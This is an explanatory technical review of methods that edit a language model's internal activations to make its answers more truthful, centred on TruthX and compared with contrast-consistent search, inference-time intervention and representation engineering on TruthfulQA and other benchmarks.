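# TruthX and other methods that edit a language model's activations to make it more truthful

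## How did earlier methods find and edit truth inside a language model?

TruthX changes a language model's internal computations while the model is answering a question, so that more of its answers are true. Zhang, Yu and Feng (2024) designed it for cases in which a model gives a false answer even though it has learned the correct one.

Such cases arise from the way people train these models. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in a very large body of human writing. That writing contains superstitions, myths and mistakes, so a model that predicts it well will sometimes repeat them. Burns, Ye and colleagues argued in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) that training on human ratings does not fully solve the problem, because raters may reward errors they cannot detect. Yet a model that gives a wrong answer in one context often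 gives the right one in another, and Li, Patel and colleagues started from this pattern in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023). The model may therefore contain the information needed for a correct answer even as it gives a false one. Researchers have tried to find that information and get the model to use it in its answers.

### Activations, heads and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each token has a vector, or list of numbers, that every layer adds to. The additions come from the layer's many attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens, and from its feed-forward module, which processes each token separately. The vector that any of these parts computes for a token is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the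 next token, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation as input and estimates some property of the text, such as whether a statement is true. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The weights form a vector, which defines a direction in the space of possible activations. A direction along which activations for true and false answers differ is called a truthful direction. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the model uses that information to produce its answers. One way to test whether it does is to edit the activations and see if the answers change.

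### How TruthfulQA scores an answer

Most of the work on editing for truth relies on one benchmark. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and conspiracies, that some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call this an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that a model is likely to give because people often write it. To make the test hard, they tried draft questions on GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They used that experience to write the other 380.

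In the main version of the test, the model writes an answer in its own words. An answer counts as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so "I have no comment" gets full marks for truth. A model could therefore get a perfect truth score by declining every question, so Lin and colleagues added a second score for informativeness. "I have no comment" scores only 0.1 out of 1 for informativeness on a question that has an answer, but the full 1 on a question that nobody can answer yet, such as who won the 2032 presidential election. The phrase comes from the standard prompt that precedes each question, where it is the reply to a sample question asking for the square root of banana.

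Papers on activation editing usually combine the two scores as True\*Info, the share of answers judged true multiplied by the share judged informative. A model that always declines to answer scores close to zero. The product is a rough measure because the true answers and the informative answers may be different answers. With a prompt that encouraged caution, GPT-3 gave 58.1% true answers and 63.3% informative ones, which multiply to about 37%, but Lin and colleagues found that only 21.4% of its answers were both. Their own combined score avoids this problem by multiplying truth and informativeness for each answer before averaging. Human judges are expensive, so most later papers use GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human verdicts with Lin and colleagues' method. In Lin and colleagues' main tests, the automatic judge of truth agreed with people on 90–96% of answers.

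The other common measure is MC1, a multiple-choice score. *New improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* describes it as giving each question one correct answer and four or five incorrect ones. The tester computes the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, and the model scores a point if the correct answer is the most probable. Blind guessing would score between 17% and 20%. The model writes no answer and has no opportunity to decline, so an edit can change MC1 and True\*Info by very different amounts.

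### Contrast-consistent search

The first of the three earlier methods, contrast-consistent search (CCS), finds a candidate for a truthful direction without labels marking statements as true or false. Burns and colleagues write out a yes-or-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No". Exactly one of the two statements must be true, and CCS does not require knowing which.

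The model processes both statements, and the researchers record an activation for each. These differ in an uninteresting way as well, since one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove that difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". They then train a probe that gives two probabilities for each question: p⁺, that the "Yes" statement is true, and p⁻, that the "No" statement is true. Training minimizes this loss, averaged over all the questions:

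loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term rewards consistency. If the "Yes" statement has a 90% chance of being true, the "No" statement should have a 10% chance. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything would satisfy this term but be useless. The second term rewards confidence by pushing the smaller of the two probabilities towards zero, and it would penalize that probe by 0.25 on each question. A probe that outputs 0 for both statements would satisfy the second term, but the first term would penalize it by 1. Both terms are small only when the probe puts one statement near 1 and the other near 0.

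The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". In their tests, Burns and colleagues tried both labellings and kept the more accurate one, so the evaluation used a small amount of information about the right answers.

In one of their experiments, they placed a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one to try to mislead the model. For a question-answering model called UnifiedQA, the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS stayed high (82.1% before and 83.8% after). Correctly answered questions in the same position had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have confused the model more than the falsehoods did. Either way, the activations still carried information about the correct answers that the model's outputs did not fully reflect.

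However, the loss has no term for truth, so a probe can achieve a low loss by detecting any feature that is present in one statement of each pair and absent from the other. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) warns that the most prominent feature left after the subtraction step need not be knowledge.

CCS was also built to read activations, not to edit them. It produces a probe whose output is used as the answer in place of the model's own, and it leaves the model unchanged. Li and colleagues pointed out that this left unclear whether directions found this way have any causal effect on what a model writes.

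### Inference-time intervention

Li and colleagues tested the causal question by pushing activations along a truthful direction while the model generates its answer. They called the method inference-time intervention (ITI), since inference means running a trained model. Unlike CCS, ITI needs labelled examples. Li and colleagues used TruthfulQA's reference answers to make 5,918 question-and-answer pairs, each labelled true or false.

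Li and colleagues fed each pair to LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion parameters, and recorded the activation of every attention head at the last token. For each head, they trained a separate probe on four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best, on the 18th head in the 14th layer, classified 83.3% of the held-out answers correctly. They compare this with 50% for random guessing, though a probe could reach about 56% by calling every answer false, since the benchmark averages 4.1 false answers and 3.2 true ones per question. The result is well above both. A single probe on all the heads together reached only 84.4%, so one head carries nearly as much usable information as the whole set.

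Li and colleagues then ranked the heads by the accuracy of their probes and kept the top K. They chose K = 48 and left the other heads unedited to disturb the model as little as possible. They did not edit the feed-forward modules.

The next step is to choose a direction in which to shift each selected head's activations. The vector from the average activation for false answers to the average activation for true answers worked better than the weights of the head's probe. On LLaMA-7B, it raised True\*Info from 30.5% to 42.3%, compared with 34.8% for the probe weights and 33.4% for a direction found by CCS. The direction that best separates true from false is evidently not the most effective one for changing the model's answers.

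While the model is answering, ITI adds a fixed vector to the output of each selected head:

new activation = old activation + α × σ × θ

Here θ is the direction from the false average to the true average, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and α is the editing strength. If θ has length one, the edit moves the activation by α standard deviations.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the shift is. Suppose a head's activations have only two numbers (real ones have many more) and average (0.1, 0.2) for false answers and (0.4, 0.6) for true ones. The difference is (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, so scaling it to length one gives θ = (0.6, 0.8). Let σ be 0.5. With α = 2, the shift is 2 × 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.6, 0.8), and an activation of (0.2, 0.1) becomes (0.8, 0.9). Li and colleagues chose α = 15 for their main setting. In this example,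 the shift would then be (4.5, 6.0), fifteen times the distance between the two averages, and would move the activations far outside their normal range.

Somewhat surprisingly, the model still writes sensible text after this edit. Li and colleagues found that shifts of 20 standard deviations in random directions barely changed its behaviour. They suggest that shifting a few heads can do little damage to fluency, while the effects of shifts that all point towards truth add up. As the strength α rises, the model answers "I have no comment" more often, and True\*Info rises and then falls.

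The same shift applies at every token of the answer, whatever the question is. Because it never varies, a developer can store it in the model's bias terms (constants that the model adds anyway), and the edit then adds almost no computation. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) steers a newer LLaMA model in a similar way, by adding α times the difference between the true and false averages, but it changes a layer's whole representation instead of selected heads. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), which reviews this kind of steering, also treats the size of the added vector as a key setting.

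Li and colleagues motivated the method with a gap of 40 percentage points between probe accuracy and generation accuracy for LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA. They do not show how they calculated it, and the most obvious subtraction from their own results, 83.3% for the best probe minus 31.6% true answers from the unedited model, gives about 52 points. The two accuracies are also hard to compare, because a probe only sorts a ready-made answer into one of two classes and would get about half right by guessing, whereas a model that writes its own answer has no such baseline. The gap is good evidence that the activations contain information that the answers do not reflect, but it does not measure how many more questions the model could answer correctly with the right edit.

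### Representation engineering

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) proposed a wider set of tools for reading and changing concepts in a model's activations, with honesty as the main example. ITI finds its direction by comparing activations for true answers with activations for false ones. For TruthfulQA, Zou and colleagues instead found theirs by comparing one model's activations under two opposite instructions.

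They start from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and responses unrelated to TruthfulQA. They use each instruction twice with the same response, once adding the words "Give a truthful answer" to the instruction and once adding "Give an untruthful answer". Because the response is identical, any difference between the two activations at a given response token must come from the added words, not from whether the response is true or false.

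To reduce many such differences to one direction, Zou and colleagues use principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the line along which a set of points is most spread out. The technique normally begins by subtracting the average, which would remove what the differences share, because they all point roughly the same way. Zou and colleagues therefore first reverse the sign of every second difference, so that the points are most spread out along the shared direction. The line the technique then finds is the reading vector. Between 5 and 128 examples are typically enough to find one, and they use a few labels to tell which end is which.

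The reading vector can be multiplied with an activation to serve as a probe, or added to it as an edit. In one demonstration, Zou and colleagues asked a model for a fact about the world, and it correctly named Mount Everest as the highest mountain. When they subtracted the reading vector from its activations, the model said the highest mountain was in the United States. They also compared several ways of finding a direction for a different concept, the pleasantness of a situation. A trained classifier gave the most accurate direction for reading, but editing with that direction had almost no effect, much as Li and colleagues had found with their probe weights.

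Like the shift in ITI, a reading vector moves the activations in the same direction for every input. Zou and colleagues considered this a weakness and introduced the contrast vector, which they compute afresh for each input. The model processes the question under both the truthful and the untruthful instruction, and the difference between the two activations is the vector to add. They apply it at every third layer over much of the network, with a strength of 0.25. Because an edit in an early layer alters what later layers receive, they edit the layers in order and recompute the difference for each one. The contrast vector had a much larger effect on MC1 than the reading vector, but it needs more than three times the usual computation for every answer.

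Low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA) moves that cost into training. Zou and colleagues attach adapters, small matrices with few numbers to train, to the weights of the attention heads and keep the original weights frozen. For each training example they compute a target activation:

target = original activation + α × contrast vector + β × reading vector

They then train the adapters until the model, given the instruction without either added phrase, produces activations close to the target. In the honesty experiments they set α to 5 and β to 0, so that only the contrast vector contributed to the target, and 40 to 80 training steps were enough. LoRRA is thus a hybrid method that changes the weights to produce a particular change in the activations. After training, they can merge the adapters into the model's weights, so the edited model takes no more compute to run than the original.

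## How does TruthX work?

Like inference-time intervention, TruthX edits activations while the model runs, but it uses a small trained network to compute each edit. Shaolei Zhang, Tian Yu and Yang Feng developed it at the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and presented it at the August 2024 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

Inference-time intervention edits only attention, and not the feed-forward modules, to limit the disturbance to the model. Zhang and colleagues thought this made it less effective, because earlier research had described the feed-forward modules as a store of the model's knowledge. If false answers can also originate there, editing only attention will miss some errors. TruthX therefore works with the output of the whole attention module and of the feed-forward module in every layer, or 64 modules in a 32-layer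 model. True and false answers were about equally easy to tell apart in the two kinds of module. But the main ablations (tests that remove one part of a method at a time) don't include a version restricted to attention, so it is unclear how much the feed-forward modules add.

### Training examples

Training starts with triples from TruthfulQA, each containing a question, a true answer and a false answer. One question is what some people can learn in their sleep, according to scientific evidence. A true answer is "People cannot learn in their sleep", and a false one is "People can learn languages in their sleep". The researchers run the model on the question once with each answer and record its activations.

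TruthX keeps only the activations at tokens that occur in both the true and the false answer, such as "learn" and "sleep". The word "languages" occurs only in the false answer, so a network trained on its activation could learn to detect the word instead of the falsehood. The activation for "sleep" still differs between the two answers, because the attention heads bring in information from the earlier words. That information includes whether the answer is true, but also simpler features such as the negation in "cannot".

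### Separating truth from meaning

The network is an auto-encoder, meaning that it learns to compress its input and then rebuild it. It has two encoders, which both receive the same activation x (4,096 numbers in a Llama model with seven billion parameters) and compress it to 1,024 numbers. One produces a "truthful" vector, h_truth, and the other a "semantic" vector, h_sem, for the rest of the content. A decoder then combines the two and rebuilds the activation:

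rebuilt x = Dec(h_sem + Attn(h_sem, h_truth))

Attn is an attention operation similar to those inside the language model. The semantic vector is the query that determines what to take from the truthful vector, so the same information about truth can affect different content differently.

Whether one vector represents truth and the other meaning depends on the training, not on this design. The training minimizes the sum of three losses. The first, the reconstruction loss, is the mean squared difference between x and the rebuilt x.

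The second is a contrastive loss, which pulls some vectors together and pushes others apart. For a vector s, let S⁺ be the vectors that should be close to it and S⁻ those that should be far away:

loss = −log [ Σ exp(sim(s, s′)/τ) over S⁺ ÷ Σ exp(sim(s, s′)/τ) over S⁺ and S⁻ ]

Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones, and τ is 0.1. Suppose S⁺ and S⁻ each have one member, and s has a similarity of 0.8 to the one in S⁺ and 0.6 to the one in S⁻. The loss is then 0.13. If the two similarities were swapped, it would be 2.13, so even modest differences in angle can change the loss a lot.

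In the truthful space, S⁺ contains vectors from all answers with the same truth label, and S⁻ contains those from all answers with the opposite label, whatever the token. In the semantic space, S⁺ contains only the vector for the same token in the other answer of the pair, and S⁻ contains vectors for other tokens in answers with the same label. The semantic vector for "sleep" should therefore be similar in true and false answers.

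The third loss, the editing loss, prepares the decoder to use altered truthful vectors, which it would otherwise never receive during training. For each pair of activations, training swaps the two truthful vectors and leaves the semantic vectors in place. For example, if the decoder receives the semantic vector of "sleep" from the true answer and the truthful vector of "sleep" from the false one, it should produce the activation from the false answer, and vice versa. The loss is the squared error in both directions.

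### From a direction to an edit

After training, Zhang and colleagues average the truthful vectors of all the true examples and subtract the average for the false ones. The difference is the editing direction, δ. Inference-time intervention also uses a difference between averages, but calculates it directly from the activations.

While the model is answering, TruthX encodes the current activation and runs the decoder twice, once with δ added to the truthful vector and once with δ subtracted. The difference between the two outputs is the shift, Δ:

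Δ = Dec(h_sem + Attn(h_sem, h_truth + δ)) − Dec(h_sem + Attn(h_sem, h_truth − δ))

new activation = x + α × Δ

The auto-encoder loses some detail when it compresses an activation x. TruthX keeps that detail because it adds a shift to x instead of replacing x with the decoder's output.

The shift Δ also varies with the activation, because the decoder and the attention step are not linear. If they were, the contribution of x would cancel out in the subtraction, and Δ would be the same for every token, like the constant vector in inference-time intervention. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Routed Activation Editing with Truth-hierarchical Preference Optimization*, class TruthX among the methods that apply one universal vector to every question. TruthX does use a fixed vector, δ, but the shift it adds to the activations is Δ, which varies. A developer can't store a varying shift in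 the model's bias terms, so TruthX needs extra computation for each token. Going by the sizes of the encoders and decoder, this is very roughly 6% of what a seven-billion-parameter model already does.

TruthX edits 10 of the 64 modules. To choose them, Zhang and colleagues classify validation examples as true or false at each module, based on whether an example's truthful vector is closer to the average for true answers or the average for false ones. They keep the 10 modules where this classification is most accurate.

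Zhang and colleagues also used validation questions to choose the editing strength, α. They set it to 1.0 when the model writes its own answers and to 4.5 for multiple choice, so a model's best True\*Info and MC1 scores come from edits of different strengths. For generation, even a weak edit has a large effect. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a chat model from Meta, has a True\*Info score of 31.90% unedited, 51.70% at α = 0.1 and 65.45% at α = 1.0. Editing only the best module at α = 1.0 gives 35.66%. These tests stop at α = 1.0, so they do not show the strength at which written answers would start to get worse.

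### Tests of the direction and the design

Zhang and colleagues compared δ with other directions and removed parts of the method one at a time, again on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Version | MC1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Unedited model | 34.64 |
| Full TruthX, editing along δ | 54.22 |
| Opposite direction, −δ | 15.54 |
| Random direction in the truthful space | 35.04 |
| Random direction at right angles to δ | 34.88 |
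| Trained on all tokens, not only shared ones | 41.62 |
| No semantic space | 43.70 |
| No attention step in the decoder | 44.19 |
| No editing loss | 45.41 |
| No contrastive loss | 34.64 |

Editing in the opposite direction lowers MC1 below the score expected from random guessing, so the edited model tends to prefer false options. The edits also change the model's written answers. When asked what type of animal it is, the unedited model said it was a human. With δ it said it was a computer program, and with −δ it said "I am a dragon."

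Random directions have almost no effect, which is good evidence that the gain comes from δ rather than from just any disturbance to the model. However, a random direction in the truthful space may decode to a much smaller shift in the activations than δ does, because training organizes that space around the difference between true and false answers. A stricter control would match the sizes of the shifts.

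Zhang and colleagues also tried learning an editing direction in the semantic space. Editing along it left MC1 unchanged at 34.64% but sometimes made the model produce repetitive or abnormal text. Editing in the truthful space caused these problems far less often. This suggests that the two encoders separated features that affect the choice between true and false answers from features needed for fluent writing.

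Every ablation lowers the score, but most versions still clearly beat the unedited model. With 817 questions, the standard error of a score near 44% is about 1.7 points, so the ranking of the three versions between 43.70% and 45.41% is not reliable. Only the contrastive loss is indispensable. Without it, nothing pushes the true and false examples apart in the truthful space, so their averages are probably almost equal, which would leave δ close to zero.

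TruthX needs few examples. The standard set-up trains and validates it on half of TruthfulQA's questions, tests it on the other half, and then swaps the halves. When Zhang and colleagues cut the 408 questions in the first half to 40 (30 for training and 10 for validation), True\*Info averaged 63.77%, compared with 65.78% for the full half. Shrinking the latent vectors from 1,024 numbers to 64 also lowered the score only slightly, to 63.58%. So little data can be enough only if the true and false answers differ in some strong and simple way. That difference could be truth itself or another feature that the benchmark's true answers share.

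### Which layers matter

The truthful vectors separate true from false answers best in the middle of the network, roughly layers 10 to 20 of 32, where accuracy reaches about 90% in some modules. Editing a single module also raises MC1 most when the module is in those layers.

Later research suggests why the early layers do worse. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes a general truth direction from one that depends on polarity, meaning whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. The polarity-dependent direction classifies affirmative statements correctly but labels true negated statements false and false ones true. At layer 7, it explained about 38% of the truth-related variance, and the general direction about 10%. By the middle layers, the general direction explained more. An edit based on early layers would risk changing the model's tendency to affirm or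 deny. TruthX mostly avoids these layers by selecting the most accurate modules.

### Transfer between models

Twelve of the models Zhang and colleagues tested have activations of the same length, so a TruthX network trained on one can run unchanged on another. The researchers tried every combination of these networks and models. The table shows MC1 for Llama-2 and two chat models fine-tuned from it, Llama-2-Chat and Vicuna. The last two columns use TruthX networks trained on models from other developers.

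| Edited model | Unedited | TruthX from Llama-2 | From Llama-2-Chat | From Vicuna | From Mistral | From Baichuan2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 31.82 | 49.94 | 48.35 | 48.10 | 21.18 | 15.06 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 34.64 | 45.65 | 54.22 | 47.49 | 18.24 | 6.24 |
| Vicuna | 36.11 | 46.27 | 49.57 | 50.67 | 20.93 | 11.14 |

Across the twelve models, using a TruthX network from a related model raised the score in 17 of 18 cases. The exception was one version of Mistral-Instruct, which lost about four points with the network from another version. When the models were unrelated, the score fell in 110 of 114 cases and rose in one, by 0.6 points. Llama-2-Chat scored even lower with the network from Baichuan2-Chat than with −δ.

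Zhang and colleagues infer that pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, largely determines the truthful direction, and that later fine-tuning hardly changes it. But fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and often alters them only slightly, so related models might share almost any direction, including ones unrelated to truth.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether directions found in a pretrained model also work in its fine-tuned version. The researchers took a truthful direction from the pretrained version of Llama-3.1-8B and used it to flip the fine-tuned version's verdicts on simple statements between "TRUE" and "FALSE". It worked about as well as the fine-tuned model's own direction, with effects within 0.04 of each other on a scale where 1 is a complete flip. The same did not hold for refusal, the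 tendency to decline harmful requests. Adding the fine-tuned model's own refusal direction made it refuse 100% of harmless requests, but adding the pretrained model's direction made it refuse only 8%. Shared weights alone therefore do not guarantee that a direction will transfer, and so do not fully explain why the truthful direction did.

Two other studies support the pretraining part of this inference. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained several kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B and measured how often each ranked a true statement above a false one. The probes all scored 100% with the pretrained weights but only 50% to 58% with random weights, where guessing would score 50%. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* describes how predicting text could produce a truth direction. It trains a one-layer toy model on sequences of two statements that are either both correct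 or both random. If the model detects that the first statement is false, it can predict the second better by being less confident in the answer it has memorized. The truth direction emerges as the model learns to do this.

The failures between unrelated models are weaker evidence. They do not show that the models represent truth differently, because two models trained separately may encode the same distinction in different coordinates, and TruthX does not translate between those coordinates. Sadeghi and Becker (2026, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*) translated between three unrelated models with a linear map fitted on neutral text. For truthfulness and sentiment, the translated probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance, and the translated editing directions kept 44–93% of their effect.

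*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that editing vectors for behaviours other than truthfulness, including toxic language, also work in a second model after a linear map is applied to them. Together, these studies make it likely that a truthful direction forms during pretraining and survives fine-tuning, but other features do too.

### Limits stated by the authors

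Zhang and colleagues do not claim that TruthX guarantees true answers. They acknowledge that it cannot supply knowledge missing from the training data, and they suggest combining it with outside information in such cases.

In a follow-up, *Truth-Aware Context Selection*, the same three researchers (Yu, Zhang and Feng, 2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat chose the correct answer to 56.7% of TruthfulQA questions with no added information, 88.8% when the prompt included true information and 10.3% when it included false information. Their method uses classifiers on the model's activations to estimate which parts of the added text are true, and stops the model from attending to the rest. When the prompt contained one piece of information, which was true half the time, the method raised accuracy from 49.1% to 62.5%. The classifiers rely on the model's own knowledge, so they are likely to be least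 reliable on facts the model never learned.

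## Did TruthX outperform the other methods?

In the original paper, TruthX outperformed the other methods by a wide margin. Zhang and colleagues compared it with eight others on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and it had the highest True\*Info and MC1 scores. Two other groups have since tested TruthX and measured True\*Info gains of about three and five points, compared with 34 in the original paper. In one of these tests, it did worse than inference-time intervention (ITI).

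### The original results

The table shows the main results. Fine-tuning here means retraining the model's weights on true answers. DoLa chooses each token by comparing the predictions of late and early layers, without editing the activations. Truth Forest, from 2024, extends ITI by training several orthogonal probes on each attention head and combining their directions.

| Method | True\*Info (%) | MC1 (%) | True (%) | Informative (%) |
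|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 31.90 | 34.64 | 36.96 | 86.29 |
| Fine-tuning | 36.10 | 24.20 | 47.10 | 76.65 |
| DoLa | 41.38 | 32.20 | 42.10 | 98.30 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 33.40 | 26.20 | 34.70 | 96.25 |
| ITI | 32.44 | 34.64 | 41.74 | 77.72 |
| Truth Forest | 54.56 | 36.70 | 67.44 | 80.91 |
| TruthX | 65.45 | 54.22 | 72.95 | 89.72 |

An edit can raise the truth score by making the model decline to answer more often. With ITI, the model answered "I have no comment" to 187 of the 817 questions, compared with 144 for Truth Forest and 87 for TruthX. These counts are close to the number of uninformative answers each method produced (about 182, 156 and 84), so ITI and Truth Forest probably lost informativeness mostly because the model declined to answer.

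The separate shares of true answers and informative answers limit how many answers could have been both, which True\*Info doesn't measure. With TruthX, at least 62.67% of answers were both, compared with at most 36.96% for the unedited model, so TruthX raised this share by at least 25 points. The possible range is 19% to 42% for ITI and 23% to 37% for the unedited model, so these results don't show whether ITI helped.

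Zhang and colleagues also applied TruthX to 12 other models. True\*Info rose for all 13, by 21 points on average, but the gains ranged from 2.25 points for ChatGLM3-6B to 33.55 for Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model used in the main table. Baichuan2-7B-Base had the biggest rise in MC1, 22.77 points, but its True\*Info rose by only 5.91.

### Mismatched baselines

Some rows of the main table contain scores from a model other than Llama-2-7B-Chat. The scores for fine-tuning and contrast-consistent search match those that Li and colleagues reported for LLaMA-7B, an older model that had not been fine-tuned for chat.

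The mismatch makes both methods look worse on MC1. Contrast-consistent search raised LLaMA-7B's score slightly, from 25.7% to 26.2%, but it appears to have lowered the score by eight points when compared with Llama-2-7B-Chat's 34.64%. Fine-tuning appears to have lowered the score by ten points, but the actual drop was 1.5. Fine-tuning also had much less data to learn from, because Li and colleagues limited it to 5% of TruthfulQA's questions for that comparison, while TruthX trains on half of them.

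The True\*Info score for contrast-consistent search comes from Li and colleagues' comparison of editing directions on LLaMA-7B, so it is a poor test of the method on Llama-2-7B-Chat. But in that comparison, the method's direction scored only about two points higher than a random direction, which scored 31.2%, so a score measured on Llama-2-7B-Chat might not have been much better.

The DoLa row may have a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues took it from other researchers' replications, and their description of the table does not name the model used. The row gives DoLa an MC2 score of 63.8%, where MC2 is the share of probability that a model assigns to the true options as a group. Later papers report much lower scores for DoLa on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with 45.37% in *TruthFlow* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) and 50.50% in *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). A different base model or a different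 prompt could explain the gap.

The table omits few-shot prompting, a strong competitor that puts sample questions with true answers into the prompt and needs no access to the activations. In Li and colleagues' comparison with 5% of the data, few-shot prompting raised LLaMA-7B's True\*Info from 30.5% to 49.5%. ITI alone reached 43.5%, and the two together reached 51.4%.

### The weak result for ITI

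The ITI row does come from the right model, but the gain of half a point is surprisingly small. Li and colleagues had reported that ITI raised scores from 32.5% to 65.1% on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions, and from 51.5% to 74.0% on Vicuna.

One possible reason is the editing strength. Zhang and colleagues used ITI's publicly available models and outputs, and Li and colleagues had released a Llama-2-7B-Chat model with the shift already built in. If Zhang and colleagues used that model, they compared an ITI edit of fixed strength with a TruthX edit whose strength they had tuned on validation questions. Li and colleagues recommend choosing the strength by trial and error for each use.

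LLaMA-7B and Alpaca allow a fairer comparison, because each group edited both models with its own method. The final scores are still hard to compare, because the groups' scores for the unedited models differ so much. Unedited Alpaca scored 32.5% in Li and colleagues' tests and 15.25% in Zhang and colleagues'. Both groups used fine-tuned GPT-3 judges, so the difference probably comes from the prompts or other settings.

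The gains are more informative. For written answers, TruthX had a clear advantage over ITI on LLaMA-7B, where it raised True\*Info by 26.3 points and ITI raised it by 11.8. It had no advantage on Alpaca, where it gained 31.8 points and ITI gained 32.6. On MC1, TruthX gained much more than ITI on both models, with 20.7 points compared with 3.1 on LLaMA-7B and 10.4 compared with 4.1 on Alpaca.

### Comparison with representation engineering

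Zhang and colleagues cite representation engineering but did not test it. Its developers had measured MC1 on the same two Llama-2 chat models, so the two methods can be roughly compared.

| Method | MC1, 7B chat model (%) | MC1, 13B chat model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited, in the representation engineering tests | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| LoRRA | 42.3 | 47.5 |
| Contrast vector | 47.9 | 54.0 |
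| Unedited, in the TruthX tests | 34.64 | 34.76 |
| TruthX | 54.22 | 54.60 |

TruthX scored about six points higher than the contrast vector on the smaller model and less than one point higher on the larger, 13B model. However, TruthX had the advantage of training on other TruthfulQA questions, which have the same style and the same kinds of misconception as the test questions. The reading vectors and LoRRA came from Alpaca's general instructions, and the contrast vector needs no training examples. The near tie on the larger model is therefore a good result for the contrast vector, although that method requires much more computation per answer than TruthX.

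Representation Engineering also reports results from choosing the option that looked most truthful in the model's activations, without editing anything. This scored between 55.0% and 58.9% on the 7B model, depending on which small set of examples was used to find the direction. One set contained 50 school science questions, and another had only the six sample questions from TruthfulQA's standard prompt, each paired with a false answer. These scores are slightly higher than TruthX's, but they measure how well reading the activations can pick the best answer from a list, which does not change what the model writes.

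The larger model could achieve much of the gain without any use of its activations. When the researchers asked the 13B model to rate how truthful each option was, using seven verbal ratings, its accuracy rose from 35.9% to 50.3%. The same approach barely helped the 7B model, which went from 31.0% to 32.2%. A low MC1 score can therefore partly reflect how the test elicits an answer.

### Other benchmarks

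If TruthX had learned something general about truth, it should also help on questions unlike those in TruthfulQA. Zhang and colleagues tested this by applying the network trained on TruthfulQA to three other benchmarks without further training. Natural Questions contains real Google searches, TriviaQA contains questions written by trivia enthusiasts, and FACTOR tests factual accuracy in three types of text. All the tests were multiple choice.

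| Benchmark | Unedited (%) | ITI (%) | TruthX (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 54.90 | 57.83 | 59.60 |
| TriviaQA | 66.75 | 65.95 | 66.79 |
| FACTOR, news | 64.67 | 53.28 | 65.83 |
| FACTOR, expert | 64.83 | 51.69 | 65.25 |
| FACTOR, wiki | 56.95 | 43.82 | 57.18 |

TruthX raised MC1 on TruthfulQA by 20 points, but nearly all of that improvement disappeared on other benchmarks. Only the gain on Natural Questions was sizeable, and the gain on TriviaQA amounted to one extra correct answer in 2,500. TruthX did not lower scores on any of the other benchmarks, whereas ITI lost 11 to 13 points on FACTOR.

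Other editing methods also gain less on datasets they weren't trained on. Liao and colleagues trained their method, query-routed activation editing, on TruthfulQA, where it raised MC1 by 24.2 points. The same trained system gained 5.2 points on Natural Questions and 3.7 on TriviaQA.

Multiple-choice results may also be weak evidence of how a method affects written answers. Wang and colleagues applied ITI to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a newer chat model from Meta, and had it write answers to questions from two benchmarks. True\*Info fell from 50.36% to 38.07% on Natural Questions and from 55.43% to 46.85% on TriviaQA. In Zhang and colleagues' multiple-choice test, however, ITI had helped on Natural Questions. Neither group reports how TruthX affects written answers on these benchmarks.

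### Later tests of TruthX

Wang and colleagues compared TruthX with their own method, TruthFlow, on Llama-2-7B-Chat. TruthFlow trains a generative model to compute a separate shift for each question. Liao and colleagues tested TruthX on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Test | Measure | Unedited (%) | ITI (%) | TruthX (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat | True\*Info | 31.90 | 32.44 | 65.45 |
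| | MC1 | 34.64 | 34.64 | 54.22 |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat | True\*Info | 44.56 | 43.11 | 49.49 |
| | MC1 | 32.03 | 30.81 | 31.54 |
| Liao and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | True\*Info | 62.0 | 69.0 | 64.9 |
| | MC1 | 39.1 | 41.1 | 42.8 |

In Wang and colleagues' test, TruthX still beat ITI on True\*Info and came second to TruthFlow, which scored 54.91%. But on MC1, TruthX got two fewer questions right than the unedited model, out of 409.

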